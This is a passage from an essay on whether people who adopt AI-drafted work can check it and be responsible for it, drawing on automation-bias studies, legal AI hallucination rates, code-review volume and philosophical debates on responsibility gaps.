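The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

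Real sources can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then could revise their answers after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, however, the physician's first answer was right and the system's was wrong. In these cases, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when they thought none of the sources supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

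These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so some of the wrong answers may have been more plausible. Giving the sources weight was also reasonable, because the system was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question saw support in its sources, and 66% when they did not. But a misstated legal holding also comes with a source, a real case that seems to be about the right subject.

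The results for programmers are mixed. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants wrote code for five tasks. Those who used an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code on four of the tasks, but rated their code as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 participants a single task and found only marginal differences. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI agent, participants often felt very confident after missing a defect, and seeing the results of an earlier round did not correct their confidence.

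Comparable experiments on practising lawyers are scarce. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never encountered one. The survey can't show whether these encounters led students to check more, since students who check more also find more fabrications. About 82% of the students knew that filing invented cases can lead to contempt of court, so ignorance of the penalty probably doesn't explain much of the difference.

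Lawyers also made mistakes before they had AI, and the full-responsibility rule has never required perfect proofreading. While testing their citation checker on appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, Liu and colleagues found more than ten errors that the lawyers had missed, including misspelt party names and wrong volume numbers. These errors were mostly harmless, though, because a reader could still find the right case.

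### How often are the tools wrong?

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, a figure that articles about legal AI often repeat. It tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search real legal documents before they answer, a method some vendors had advertised as a way to eliminate hallucinations. The journal version is dated 2025, but the results appeared in May 2024, so they describe products that are now at least two and a half years old. Demir still relied on them in October 2026, which suggests that nobody has published a comparable test of the current products.

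Later studies measure other things. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of citations wrong, counting only those that do not exist or that attach the wrong name to a real case. If each citation carried that risk independently, about 74% of briefs with 20 citations would contain at least one false one. With the best model from 2024, which fabricated 1.23% of citations, the share would be 22%. The true shares are probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the same documents.

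The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions it cannot answer correctly. In November 2026 it reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two strongest public models. The October rates were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These rates cover only the questions a model doesn't get right. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses on 59% of the rest gives about six wrong answers. The guessing rate still matters a great deal to an adopter, because a guess looks like any other answer. If the model admits it doesn't know, Ana can see where she needs to look.

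### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People are worse at spotting things they seldom see, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Errors may therefore become harder to catch as AI tools improve and make fewer of them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), participants missed a larger share of the targets as the targets became rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets.

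Part of the explanation is that suspicions are less often right when errors are rare. Suppose 60% of misstated holdings and 5% of accurate ones seem slightly odd to Ana. If half of all holdings were misstated, 92% of the odd-looking ones would be wrong. If only 1% were misstated, 11% of the odd-looking ones would be wrong, and she might well stop following up her suspicions.

People may also deal with more defects right after they have seen the agent fail. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants dealt with 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The study is small and describes the pattern as suggestive. If it holds, it would matter for Ana, who might read 50 accurate holdings between two false ones.

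The prevalence effect also means that most experiments on automation bias probably overstate how well people catch AI errors in everyday use. The AI advice was wrong in half of the Pakistani trial's altered cases, in four of the seven tables that Beck and colleagues scored, and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Someone who uses a good AI agent every day will see errors far less often, and has no experimenter telling them to keep looking.

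How much a second reader helps depends on how the firm combines the two opinions. In the experiment where people missed more than half of the rare targets, pooling more judgements did not reduce the misses, because a majority vote misses whatever most people overlook. If three readers each have a 55% chance of missing an error, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will miss it 57% of the time, but all three will miss it only 17% of the time. A firm that acts on any single objection will therefore catch more errors, though it will also have to deal with more false alarms.

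A more accurate tool can still leave fewer errors, even if readers catch a smaller share of them. If a tool misstates 100 of 1,000 holdings and readers catch 70% of the errors, 30 remain. If a better tool misstates 10 and readers catch only 40%, six remain. Courts would receive better briefs, but the people who sign them would be less likely to catch any given error.

### Green's case against human oversight

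Governments that use algorithms have relied on human checkers for years. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, policies and guidance documents, covering tools such as the risk scores that US judges use in bail and sentencing decisions. Some of these policies restrict decisions that software makes alone, but an agency can get around the restriction by having an official approve each decision without thinking. Others let officials override the software, or require their review to be "meaningful".

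Green argues that people cannot do what these policies ask. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override risk scores, but often to detain people the software recommended releasing. Training and explicit instructions to verify do not remove automation bias, and explanations of an algorithm's output can increase trust in wrong answers. Human oversight therefore gives the public a false sense of security, and it moves accountability from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. These staff can end up in what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

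Newer results support a weaker version of this argument. After seeing the AI system's answers, the physicians in the dermatology study corrected 110 of their own mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the system was wrong and they had been right, they resisted it in 31 of 48 decisions. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. It reports much weaker evidence of bias when experts did tasks from their own work, and suggests that online workers often had little reason to be careful. However, wrong advice strongly affected the Pakistani physicians and the radiologists, who were doing something close to their usual jobs.

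Green is also too pessimistic about explanations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easier than working it out alone. It also helps if people make their own decision before they see the machine's. A link to the exact paragraph of a judgment makes a holding much easier to check, but it doesn't reveal an argument that the brief leaves out.

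The rule itself may improve checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A lawyer who expects to answer for every citation may read more carefully than an online worker does. Ana can also check the AI's work by opening the case, whereas Green's officials had to judge predictions about what a defendant might do, which nobody can look up.

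But studies that find an average benefit do not fully answer Green. A hospital can reasonably adopt a tool that corrects 110 wrong answers and makes 23 correct ones wrong. Under the full-responsibility rule, the adopter is responsible for each of the 23 errors and gets no credit for the 110 corrections. Human review may also add less than people assume. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises randomised trials in which physicians working with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

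### Forty-five times as much code

Even someone who is good at finding errors has limited time to look for them. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If a colleague needed 20 minutes to review one engineer's daily code in 2024, the same review would now take more than 15 hours.

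The ratio somewhat overstates the problem, since the amount of code is a poor measure of how much there is to understand, and some of the extra code may be routine. But at anything like this ratio, a person cannot carefully read every line. An engineer can instead read the parts where a mistake would do the most damage, decide which tests the code must pass, or inspect a sample. Sampling is good for estimating how often the software errs but poor for finding particular errors. If ten of 1,000 changes are defective, an engineer who reads 50 at random has only about a 40% chance of seeing any of the defective ones.

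So the engineer who approves the code is vouching mainly for a process. Voss, in *The Code You Did Not Write*, points out that the standard tool for finding who wrote a line of code now often identifies someone who only accepted it. Voss argues that a signature meaning only "I did not object" is hardly a signature. In a survey reported in *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025), 26% of software professionals said they would be comfortable deploying AI-generated code without review.

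Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used an AI agent to write the analysis scripts, compute the statistics and draft the manuscript for their paper *More Effort or a Different Model?*. AI models also classified some of the data, and the authors state that "no person checked these codes". They reviewed the analysis and the text, and "take full responsibility" for the paper. Their disclosure is more honest than most and lets readers decide how far to trust each part, but they have accepted responsibility for classifications they did not check.

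Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* argues that producing one more AI output takes few resources, but holding someone accountable for it usually requires a person to examine that case. Organisations respond by nominally keeping a human reviewer while the number of cases grows beyond what anyone could examine. Its example is the health insurer Cigna, whose physicians reportedly denied claims in batches and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. By comparison, Ana had three minutes per citation in case C.

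The article proposes to measure the lag by how much an institution's capacity to explain, intervene and correct grows when its output grows. If an organisation uses an AI system a hundred times as much, who reviews the additional decisions, and who can stop the system?

This argument applies more strongly to checking than to judging. A court can hold lawyers accountable by concentrating on the filings that somebody disputes. If the number of briefs grows tenfold and the share with errors falls to a tenth of what it was, the number of disputes need not grow. But somebody still has to look through ten times as many briefs to find the same number of errors. Patients whose claims Cigna denied at least knew about the denial, whereas a person harmed by a misstated holding may never find out about it.

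Better software can reduce the amount of work people have to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An organisation that compared only the systems' accuracy would not have known that one needed about a quarter less review.

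### How much can software check?

The natural reply to all of this is that software can do the checking, since it does not get bored and can read as fast as other software writes. For existence this is largely right, as the results for two of the AI agents that Liu and colleagues tested as citation checkers show:

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases found | 100% | 94% |
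| Wrong case names found | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotations found | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated holdings found | 83% | 66% |
| Share of flagged passages with a planted error | 41% | 76% |

Both agents did worse on checks that depended more on understanding the case. Claude Code's flags were right more often than GPT-5's, but it missed more errors, so Ana would have to choose between reading more false flags with GPT-5 and missing more errors with Claude Code. Newer models have since overtaken both agents and may do better. But GPT-5 found only 53% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers, and a stronger model would face the same gap.

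Software can also help judge whether reasoning holds. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the papers' computer code, which one thought a human reviewer would not have opened. But one scientist checked an AI reviewer's criticism by asking Claude Code, another AI agent, so it is unclear how much the scientist contributed to the check.

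Review is less reliable when only someone who knows what the work is for can see the mistake. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments on AI code review. Claude found five textbook bugs in every run. When finding a bug required knowledge of a particular field, AI reviewers found some bugs every time and others never. One function used the wrong method to estimate rates between known values, and in all five runs the AI reviewer raised a different issue and declared the method correct.

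A specification of what the code should do would have exposed that bug. A lawyer can write something similar for a brief by listing the arguments it must make and the points it must not concede. But she has to do that thinking herself, and it is the part of the work where an AI agent saves her the least time.

Automated checks also bring back automation bias in another form. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes following wrong advice from overlooking a problem because the software did not flag it. If Ana's checker flags two thirds of misstated holdings and she reads only the flagged passages, she will miss the remaining third.

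## Is anyone to blame when a careful adopter misses an error?

Even careful readers miss some errors in AI drafts. When Ana overlooks a misstated holding in case B despite a careful check, she is answerable for it but may not deserve blame. If nobody else deserves blame either, and the harm still seems to call for it, there is a responsibility gap. Philosophers have argued about these gaps since 2004, mostly with driverless vehicles and autonomous weapons in mind. A brief is different because a person has to decide to file it before it can do harm.

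### The argument for a gap

With ordinary machines, it is usually clear who is responsible. The operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so she can control it and is responsible for how she uses it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the example of a candle. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

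A machine that keeps learning after it is sold does not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, and no operator chose it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own rather than by mistake. Sparrow rejects blaming the programmers, the commander or the machine. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, summarise why: the programmers could not predict what the machine would learn, the commander's orders did not determine its targets, and the machine lacks the inner life that a responsible being needs. Sparrow believes that a just war requires somebody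 to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

The argument has these steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew, or should have known, the relevant facts.
2. Nobody can fully predict or control what a learning system does.
3. So for some of the harms that learning systems cause, no person deserves blame.
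4. The systems cannot deserve blame either.
5. Some of these harms nevertheless call for blame.
6. So some harms call for blame that nobody deserves.

The argument needs its fifth step to show that Ana's case is a responsibility gap and not just bad luck. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that the leading theories can assign and the amount that strong intuitions demand. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, such as when a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Society then bears the cost.

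Matthias also claims that nobody can be liable for what a learning machine does. That does not follow, because some forms of liability, such as an employer's vicarious liability, do not require control. The argument is much stronger when limited to blame.

Matthias considers having an expert check the machine's work, and one of his examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He rejects expert checking, arguing that nobody would need the machines if every machine could have an expert to control it. That is wrong about drafting, because Ana is an expert and the AI agent is still useful to her if checking a brief takes less time than writing one. Matthias has a better reason when he says that people cannot supervise a machine that works too fast for them or has information they lack. An engineer who approves 45 times as much code as in 2024 is close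 to that position.

Sparrow accepted that the problem would not arise in the short to medium term if an operator had to approve every decision to use lethal force. But he expected armies to remove the operator eventually, because the reasons for building autonomous weapons are also reasons to let them fire without waiting for human approval.

### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four problems, the gap in culpability. The table applies their distinctions to adopted work.

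| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Ana misses a misstated holding despite a careful check |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to the people affected | A doctor adopts an AI diagnosis and cannot tell the patient what it is based on |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decision to a public forum | A welfare office adopts a decision from a contractor's software, and the contractor will not explain how it works |
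| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | A junior lawyer knows that she should check a brief but cannot resist her supervisor's order to sign |

Ana's signature gives the court somebody to question. She can explain how she checked the brief, but perhaps not why the AI agent chose a particular case. This matters little in court, because a legal argument is judged on what it says and the authorities it cites, which the judge can read. It matters more for a diagnosis that depends on a pattern in an image, because the doctor's only reason may be that the software is usually right.

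Signing also makes a lawyer's duty clear to her, but it doesn't give her the time or power to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe soldiers who know they must use an AI weapon lawfully but lack the training to do so, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Ana is in a similar position in case C.

They also point out that gaps in culpability existed before learning machines, since a large bureaucracy can cause harm without any of its members being clearly at fault. They worry that people will take less care when they can escape blame, that victims will then be less likely to get compensation, and that the public may look for a scapegoat.

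### Is control over the risk enough?

One way to deny that there is a gap is to argue that responsibility requires less control than Matthias thinks. According to Oimann and Tollon, Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander who cannot control what an autonomous weapon does can still control the risk that it will do harm, and that this is enough to hold the commander responsible.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, defends a similar view using the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but the chapter holds her responsible because she knew a seizure was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive. Likewise, the owner of a self-driving car does not know when it will crash, but he knows, or ought to know, that it could hit a cyclist.

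Matthias anticipated this reply. He wrote that statistics about a machine's performance are no guarantee against errors and therefore do not help decide who is responsible. But blame does not normally require certainty. A drunk driver doesn't know whether he will hit anyone, and if he hits someone, we blame him because he took a risk he should not have taken.

This defence has the opposite problem of making too many people responsible. A sober and careful driver also knows that accidents happen, and every lawyer who uses an AI agent knows that it may misstate a holding. If taking a known risk were enough for blame, Ana would be to blame in case B just for using the software, and a partner who relies on junior lawyers would be to blame for their mistakes. The chapter avoids some of this difficulty by defining a responsible person as a suitable candidate for punishment, who may not deserve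 any. It also concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. But blame depends on whether the risk was reasonable to take, as well as whether the person knew about it.

Another of the chapter's examples is closer to adoption. A soldier sends a drone to find a terror suspect, looks at what it found and orders it to fire, but a manufacturing defect has led the drone to the wrong person. According to the chapter, the soldier is responsible, but probably less so than if he had used a pistol, because he relied on the drone's information. Ana, unlike the soldier, can open the case and read the holding herself, so she has less of an excuse than he does if she doesn't. If she reads it and still misses the error, she has a better excuse than he does, because she did not simply trust the machine.

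So whether she is to blame depends on how much checking is reasonable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whom Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took proper precautions. Society accepts this as long as engineers make the risk as low as they feasibly can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, but people disagree about what the standard for AI should be. The standard for briefs is also disputed, since *Noland* and the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 seem to set different ones.

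### Can our practices adapt?

Daniel Tigard denies the responsibility gap for a different reason. As Oimann and Tollon explain, he follows the philosopher Peter Strawson, who argued in 1962 that holding people responsible comes before being responsible. On this view, a person is responsible because it is fitting to respond to them with attitudes such as resentment or gratitude, and no prior fact about their control settles the matter. Tigard adds that people can demand an explanation from someone without blaming them, and that they can adapt their practices to new technology, as they have to other changes.

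Oimann and Tollon found no author who combines Strawson's view with a belief in responsibility gaps. Those who believe in gaps think responsibility requires control and knowledge, whatever people's practices are. Oimann and Tollon therefore see much of the dispute as an old disagreement about responsibility in general. They take no side on whether gaps exist.

If blaming practices alone determined who is blameworthy, a society could make small children blameworthy by starting to blame them, which is absurd. Followers of Strawson usually answer that a response also has to be fitting. They then need to explain why resentment towards Ana would be fitting in case B, which is hard to do without mentioning what she could have known and done. If courts began to blame everyone who signs a false statement, that would change what happens to Ana, but it would not show that she had done anything wrong.

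Tigard is more convincing about responses other than blame. It is fitting to expect Ana to correct the brief and explain how she checked it, even if nobody should resent her.

### Too much responsibility?

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues instead that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible for it, in the sense of being answerable. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm, even if they are not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm.

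His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death has nothing to do with him. He owes them an acknowledgement and an account of what he did, even if all he can say is that he did his best.

Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach but fails to, he still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The lorry driver fulfilled his duty to guard against hitting anyone, but the harm that his precautions were meant to prevent happened anyway. The next best thing he can do is answer to the family.

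With AI, many people meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road is clear, and the software wrongly treats a brief gap in the fog as safe conditions. Dan has fitted the car with tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. The car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds both Carol and Dan answerable, along with any testers, regulators and designers who contributed. A smaller contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer but does not remove it.

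Nobody has the time to question everyone who contributed to a harm, but singling out a few seems arbitrary and unjust. In Ana's case, the developer of the AI agent and the person at her firm who chose it are probably answerable too. Adoption makes this dilemma easier to resolve, because it is not arbitrary to begin with the person who told the court that the brief was sound. The judge can then question others, although in practice many judges will stop with Ana.

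One objection is that answering for an error is not the same as deserving blame, so the gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that with a fair and workable system of answerability, it is unclear what people would still need blame for, unless the answers reveal that someone was at fault. This is persuasive about case B. Once Ana has shown what she read and corrected the error, the court would gain little by condemning her. But Kiener's reply suggests only that the missing blame is no great loss. It doesn't fill the gap by showing that someone deserves blame.

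### Does a gap matter?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps, where nobody is responsible for a harm, may arise, but he sees little reason to worry about them. A common fear is that people will stop trying to prevent harm if nobody is responsible for it. Königs answers that anyone whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm is still to blame. A gap arises only if nobody was careless or malicious, so people still have a reason to be careful.

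Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, considers this position incoherent. He argues that a responsibility gap must be a problem, just as a calamity must bother somebody, because the word "gap" means that something that ought to be there is missing. Königs had foreseen this objection and said that if gaps are problematic by definition, he would deny that they exist. Champagne says he would count this as progress, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "gap".

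Champagne argues that a truly autonomous robot's decisions have no causal link to its maker's, so it makes no sense to trace the harm to the maker's carelessness. On this view, if such a robot murdered people, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. This goes too far even for robots, since someone who releases a dangerous machine helps to cause what it does. The argument does not apply at all to adopted work, because Ana causes the misstated holding to reach the judge when she files the brief.

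Champagne is right that blame has useful effects, such as deterring harm. But in case B, Ana was already as careful as anyone could reasonably ask. Blaming her would change her behaviour only if it made her check more than is reasonable or give up AI altogether. If society wants lawyers to use AI less because even careful use does damage, it can make them pay for the damage without pretending they did wrong.

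Blame can also express respect for a victim. The Cambridge chapter accepts this but points out that there are other ways to express it. Its example is a funeral, which honours a dead soldier whether or not anyone is to blame for the death. After an error in a brief, a prompt correction, an apology and payment for the opponent's wasted time would probably express most of the respect that blame could.

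John Danaher has seen both a danger and a benefit in responsibility gaps. In 2016 he described a "retribution gap", in which people want someone to punish after a harm but AI may leave them without a suitable target. According to Oimann and Tollon, Steven Kraaijeveld replied that this desire is a poor guide to who deserves punishment. His reply matters more when a person has adopted the AI's output, because people who want to punish someone can easily target whoever signed the brief, whether or not that person is at fault. Elish's moral crumple zone is a danger of this kind.

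In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Danaher finds some value in responsibility gaps. Some decisions wrong somebody whichever option is chosen, as when two patients need the only available ventilator. The people who make these decisions may suffer long afterwards, and leaving some decisions to a machine could spare them that. But the relief would largely disappear if a doctor had to adopt the machine's decision as her own, because she would then be making the choice herself. Ana faced a holding that she could have read differently, not a tragic choice, so this argument gives no reason to welcome a gap in her case.

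### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

The driver with epilepsy could not steer during her seizure. If she is to blame for the cyclist's injury, it is because of her earlier decision to drive. Philosophers call this tracing. A person who lacked control or knowledge when the harm happened can still be to blame if that lack resulted from an earlier, unreasonable choice and they could have foreseen the kind of harm that followed. Someone who drives through a red light without knowing the rule is to blame in the same way, because drivers have a duty to learn the rules.

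Case A is a clear example. Ana doesn't know that the statement of law is false when the judge reads it, because she decided to file the brief without reading it. Any lawyer can foresee that an unread AI draft may contain errors, and she could easily have read it first. So there is no responsibility gap, however unpredictable the AI agent was.

A learning machine's unpredictability matters much less for adopted work than for a weapon or a lift. Matthias's problem is that nobody can know what such a machine will do next. Ana does not have to predict anything, because the draft is finished before she reads it. If she is free to refuse it, she also has complete control over whether it reaches the court. Only the knowledge condition of Matthias's argument still applies, so we should ask whether a reasonable check would have revealed the error.

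In case B, a reasonable check would not have caught the error, so any blame has to come from an earlier choice. Ana would be partly to blame if she took on more cases than she could handle or used a tool she knew was worse than the alternatives, but then she would not have done everything one could reasonably ask. The developer might be to blame if it knew that the agent stated doubtful holdings with confidence and could easily have added a warning. If the developer, the firm and Ana all took reasonable care, nobody deserves blame.

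It is still not obvious that this is a gap and not just an accident. Suppose a junior colleague had drafted the brief and misstated the holding because he skimmed the decision. Ana checks it as carefully as before and misses the error. Her colleague deserves some blame for his carelessness. If an AI agent writes the same sentence, the error is just as bad, but no careless person wrote it, so using AI has removed someone who would have been to blame. If the colleague had instead read the decision carefully and honestly misunderstood it, nobody would have been to blame, and replacing him with an AI agent would create no new gap.

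The loss seems small even in the first version. Blame might have made the colleague read more carefully next time. When an AI agent makes the error, the firm can try to prevent a repeat by reporting it to the developer, changing its software or checking that kind of holding twice. The firm cannot expect an AI agent to feel sorry, but few opponents or judges need the drafter of a brief to feel sorry.

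Better software should make blameless errors rarer, even if they become a larger share of the errors that remain and so of the cases that reach a court. Suppose an AI tool misstates 100 of 1,000 holdings, and half of these errors go to lawyers who check carefully and half to lawyers who do not check at all. If the careful lawyers catch 70% of their 50 errors, they miss 15, and all 50 of the unchecked errors also remain. No adopter is to blame for 15 of the 65 remaining errors, or 23%. Now suppose a better tool misstates only ten holdings, and the careful lawyers catch 40% of their five because rare errors are harder to spot. They miss three and the other five go unchecked, so the blameless share rises to three in eight, or 38%.

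### When the supervisor gives the order

In case C, Ana's excuse is the pressure she was under, because people generally deserve less blame for giving in to pressure that most others would also find hard to resist. She cannot plead ignorance, since she knows that she has not checked the brief properly.

Her supervisor has no such excuse. He knew how little time she had, and he could have asked for an extension, cut the brief or checked some of the citations himself. Even if he never saw the false statement, his ignorance resulted from his decision to have the brief filed without a proper check.

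Ana deserves less blame because of the pressure on her, and her supervisor deserves blame because he created that pressure. It is slightly misleading to say that the blame moves from her to him. Kiener adopts the principle that how responsible a person is depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them, which implies that the supervisor's guilt does not make Ana less guilty. If she had been happy to skip the check and would have done so without being told, both would be fully to blame.

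### What remains of the gap

When a person must adopt an AI agent's output before it takes effect, the responsibility gap shrinks to errors that a reasonable check would have missed and that nobody else could reasonably have been expected to prevent. Nobody is to blame for those errors, but Ana still has to answer for the brief, and the law can still determine who pays for the harm.

This is true only while adopters can check what they adopt. Sparrow's prediction about weapons could also come true in offices. An organisation that uses AI agents for their speed has a reason to keep speeding up human approval, until the approver has no real chance of finding an error. The managers who chose that volume of work are then to blame, unless their choice was reasonable. Matthias thought that society could not do without machines that nobody can supervise. That may be true of nuclear power plant controls,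 but it is hard to believe of court filings. Lawyers wrote those without AI until a few years ago, and a firm that produces more briefs than its lawyers can check could produce fewer.

The size of the remaining gap also depends on what counts as a reasonable check. A lawyer who misses an error after reading only the passages that matter most to the argument is blameless if that is all lawyers have to read, but has done too little if they must read every cited decision in full. The stricter standard therefore leaves a smaller gap.

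## Can a person become responsible by declaring it?

If Ana misses a misstated holding despite a careful check, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the error. People who adopt AI work often state that they take responsibility for it, and such statements seem designed for these cases. The Linux kernel's rules require people to take "full responsibility", and Shen and colleagues accepted it for their paper. Some philosophers believe such a statement can make a person responsible for something they would not otherwise be responsible for. Others think no statement is necessary.

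### A blank cheque for a robot's actions

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose such a declaration for war. They accept Sparrow's argument that nobody would be to blame if a fully autonomous robot attacked surrendering soldiers. Their remedy is "blank check" responsibility, which would require a president or general to accept the blame or praise for whatever the robots did as a condition of taking office. This agreement would replace the missing causal link between the leader and the attack, much as agreement among people links the word "chair" to chairs.

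Champagne and Tonkens admit that this resembles scapegoating, but they think consent makes it fair. A ship's captain accepts blame for her officers' actions when she takes the post, even if nobody can trace those actions to her. The arrangement should also make commanders careful, because a general who expects to be punished for a massacre has a strong reason to make sure the robots don't cause one, or not to deploy them. If nobody is willing to sign, the army should not use the robots.

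Ana's signature is less open-ended than the general's, because she can read the finished brief and see what she is accepting, while the general signs before the robots have done anything. An engineer who accepts responsibility in advance for everything an AI agent merges overnight is much closer to the general's position.

### Why a declaration cannot create blame

Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, objects that blame requires fault. If the general tested the robots thoroughly and had no reason to expect the attack, she is not at fault, and blaming her would be a mistake whatever she signed. If she was at fault, she deserves blame even without the declaration. Philosophers disagree about whether blame is a judgement, an emotion such as resentment, or a change in a relationship, but on each of these views it responds to a fault. A declaration cannot create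 that fault, just as declaring that you deserve hatred does not make it fitting for others to hate you.

This is convincing, and it applies to case B. If Ana announces that she is to blame for the misstated holding, she may be generous, but her statement is false. A declaration can lead to blame only indirectly. If Ana promises her client to read all 20 decisions in full and reads only ten, she is to blame for breaking her promise, even if the court would have accepted less.

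Champagne and Tonkens could rely on strict liability instead of blame, which would allow a court to convict someone without proving fault. Kiener rejects this too, because strict liability offences are mostly minor, carry little stigma, and usually place the burden of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it. A general convicted of killing civilians would face severe stigma, and she isn't the one who gains most from the robots. Her consent would make a difference only if she had a real choice. But if she can refuse responsibility whenever she likes, there may be nobody to hold responsible, and if she cannot refuse it, she has little control over what she will be punished for.

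These arguments are much weaker against making a lawyer pay for an opponent's wasted time. Having to pay those costs carries less stigma than being held responsible for a war crime, and a lawyer who saves a day's work by using an AI agent does gain from the risk. People also often make themselves liable for money by declaration. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend can't, and nobody thinks she has done anything wrong. So in case B, a declaration could make Ana liable for her opponent's costs. Professional discipline does carry a stigma, so it should still depend on fault.

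### What taking responsibility changes

Kiener thinks a declaration can also make a person answerable. He calls this a normative power, meaning an ability to change people's duties or permissions simply by communicating the intention to change them. A patient who consents to an operation gives the surgeon permission to perform it. Someone who promises to help a friend move house creates a duty to turn up. In the same way, someone who takes responsibility for harm caused by AI creates a duty to explain it to the people it affected. Other duties may follow, such as apologising, finding out how those people are and taking precautions against a repeat.

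Kiener adapts David Owens's account of promises to show that this power exists. Owens argues that promises are valuable because they give the recipient authority over the person who made them. The recipient can insist on the promise or release the other person from it. Kiener argues that people who have suffered harm have a similar interest. They want somebody to owe them an explanation, not just happen to offer one, and they want to decide whether to insist on it, because this gives them an active part in what happens next.

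Kiener limits who can use the power to take responsibility. A person must have taken part in developing or using the AI system, because victims could find it irrelevant or even insulting if a stranger claimed responsibility. Taking responsibility has more value if the person was close to the harm, as users usually are, or made an important contribution to it, as developers sometimes do. A person can do it before or after the harm. Formal settings require an explicit statement, but elsewhere an apology may be enough. Taking responsibility is normally voluntary, but Kiener believes it can become a duty if the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully take responsibility.

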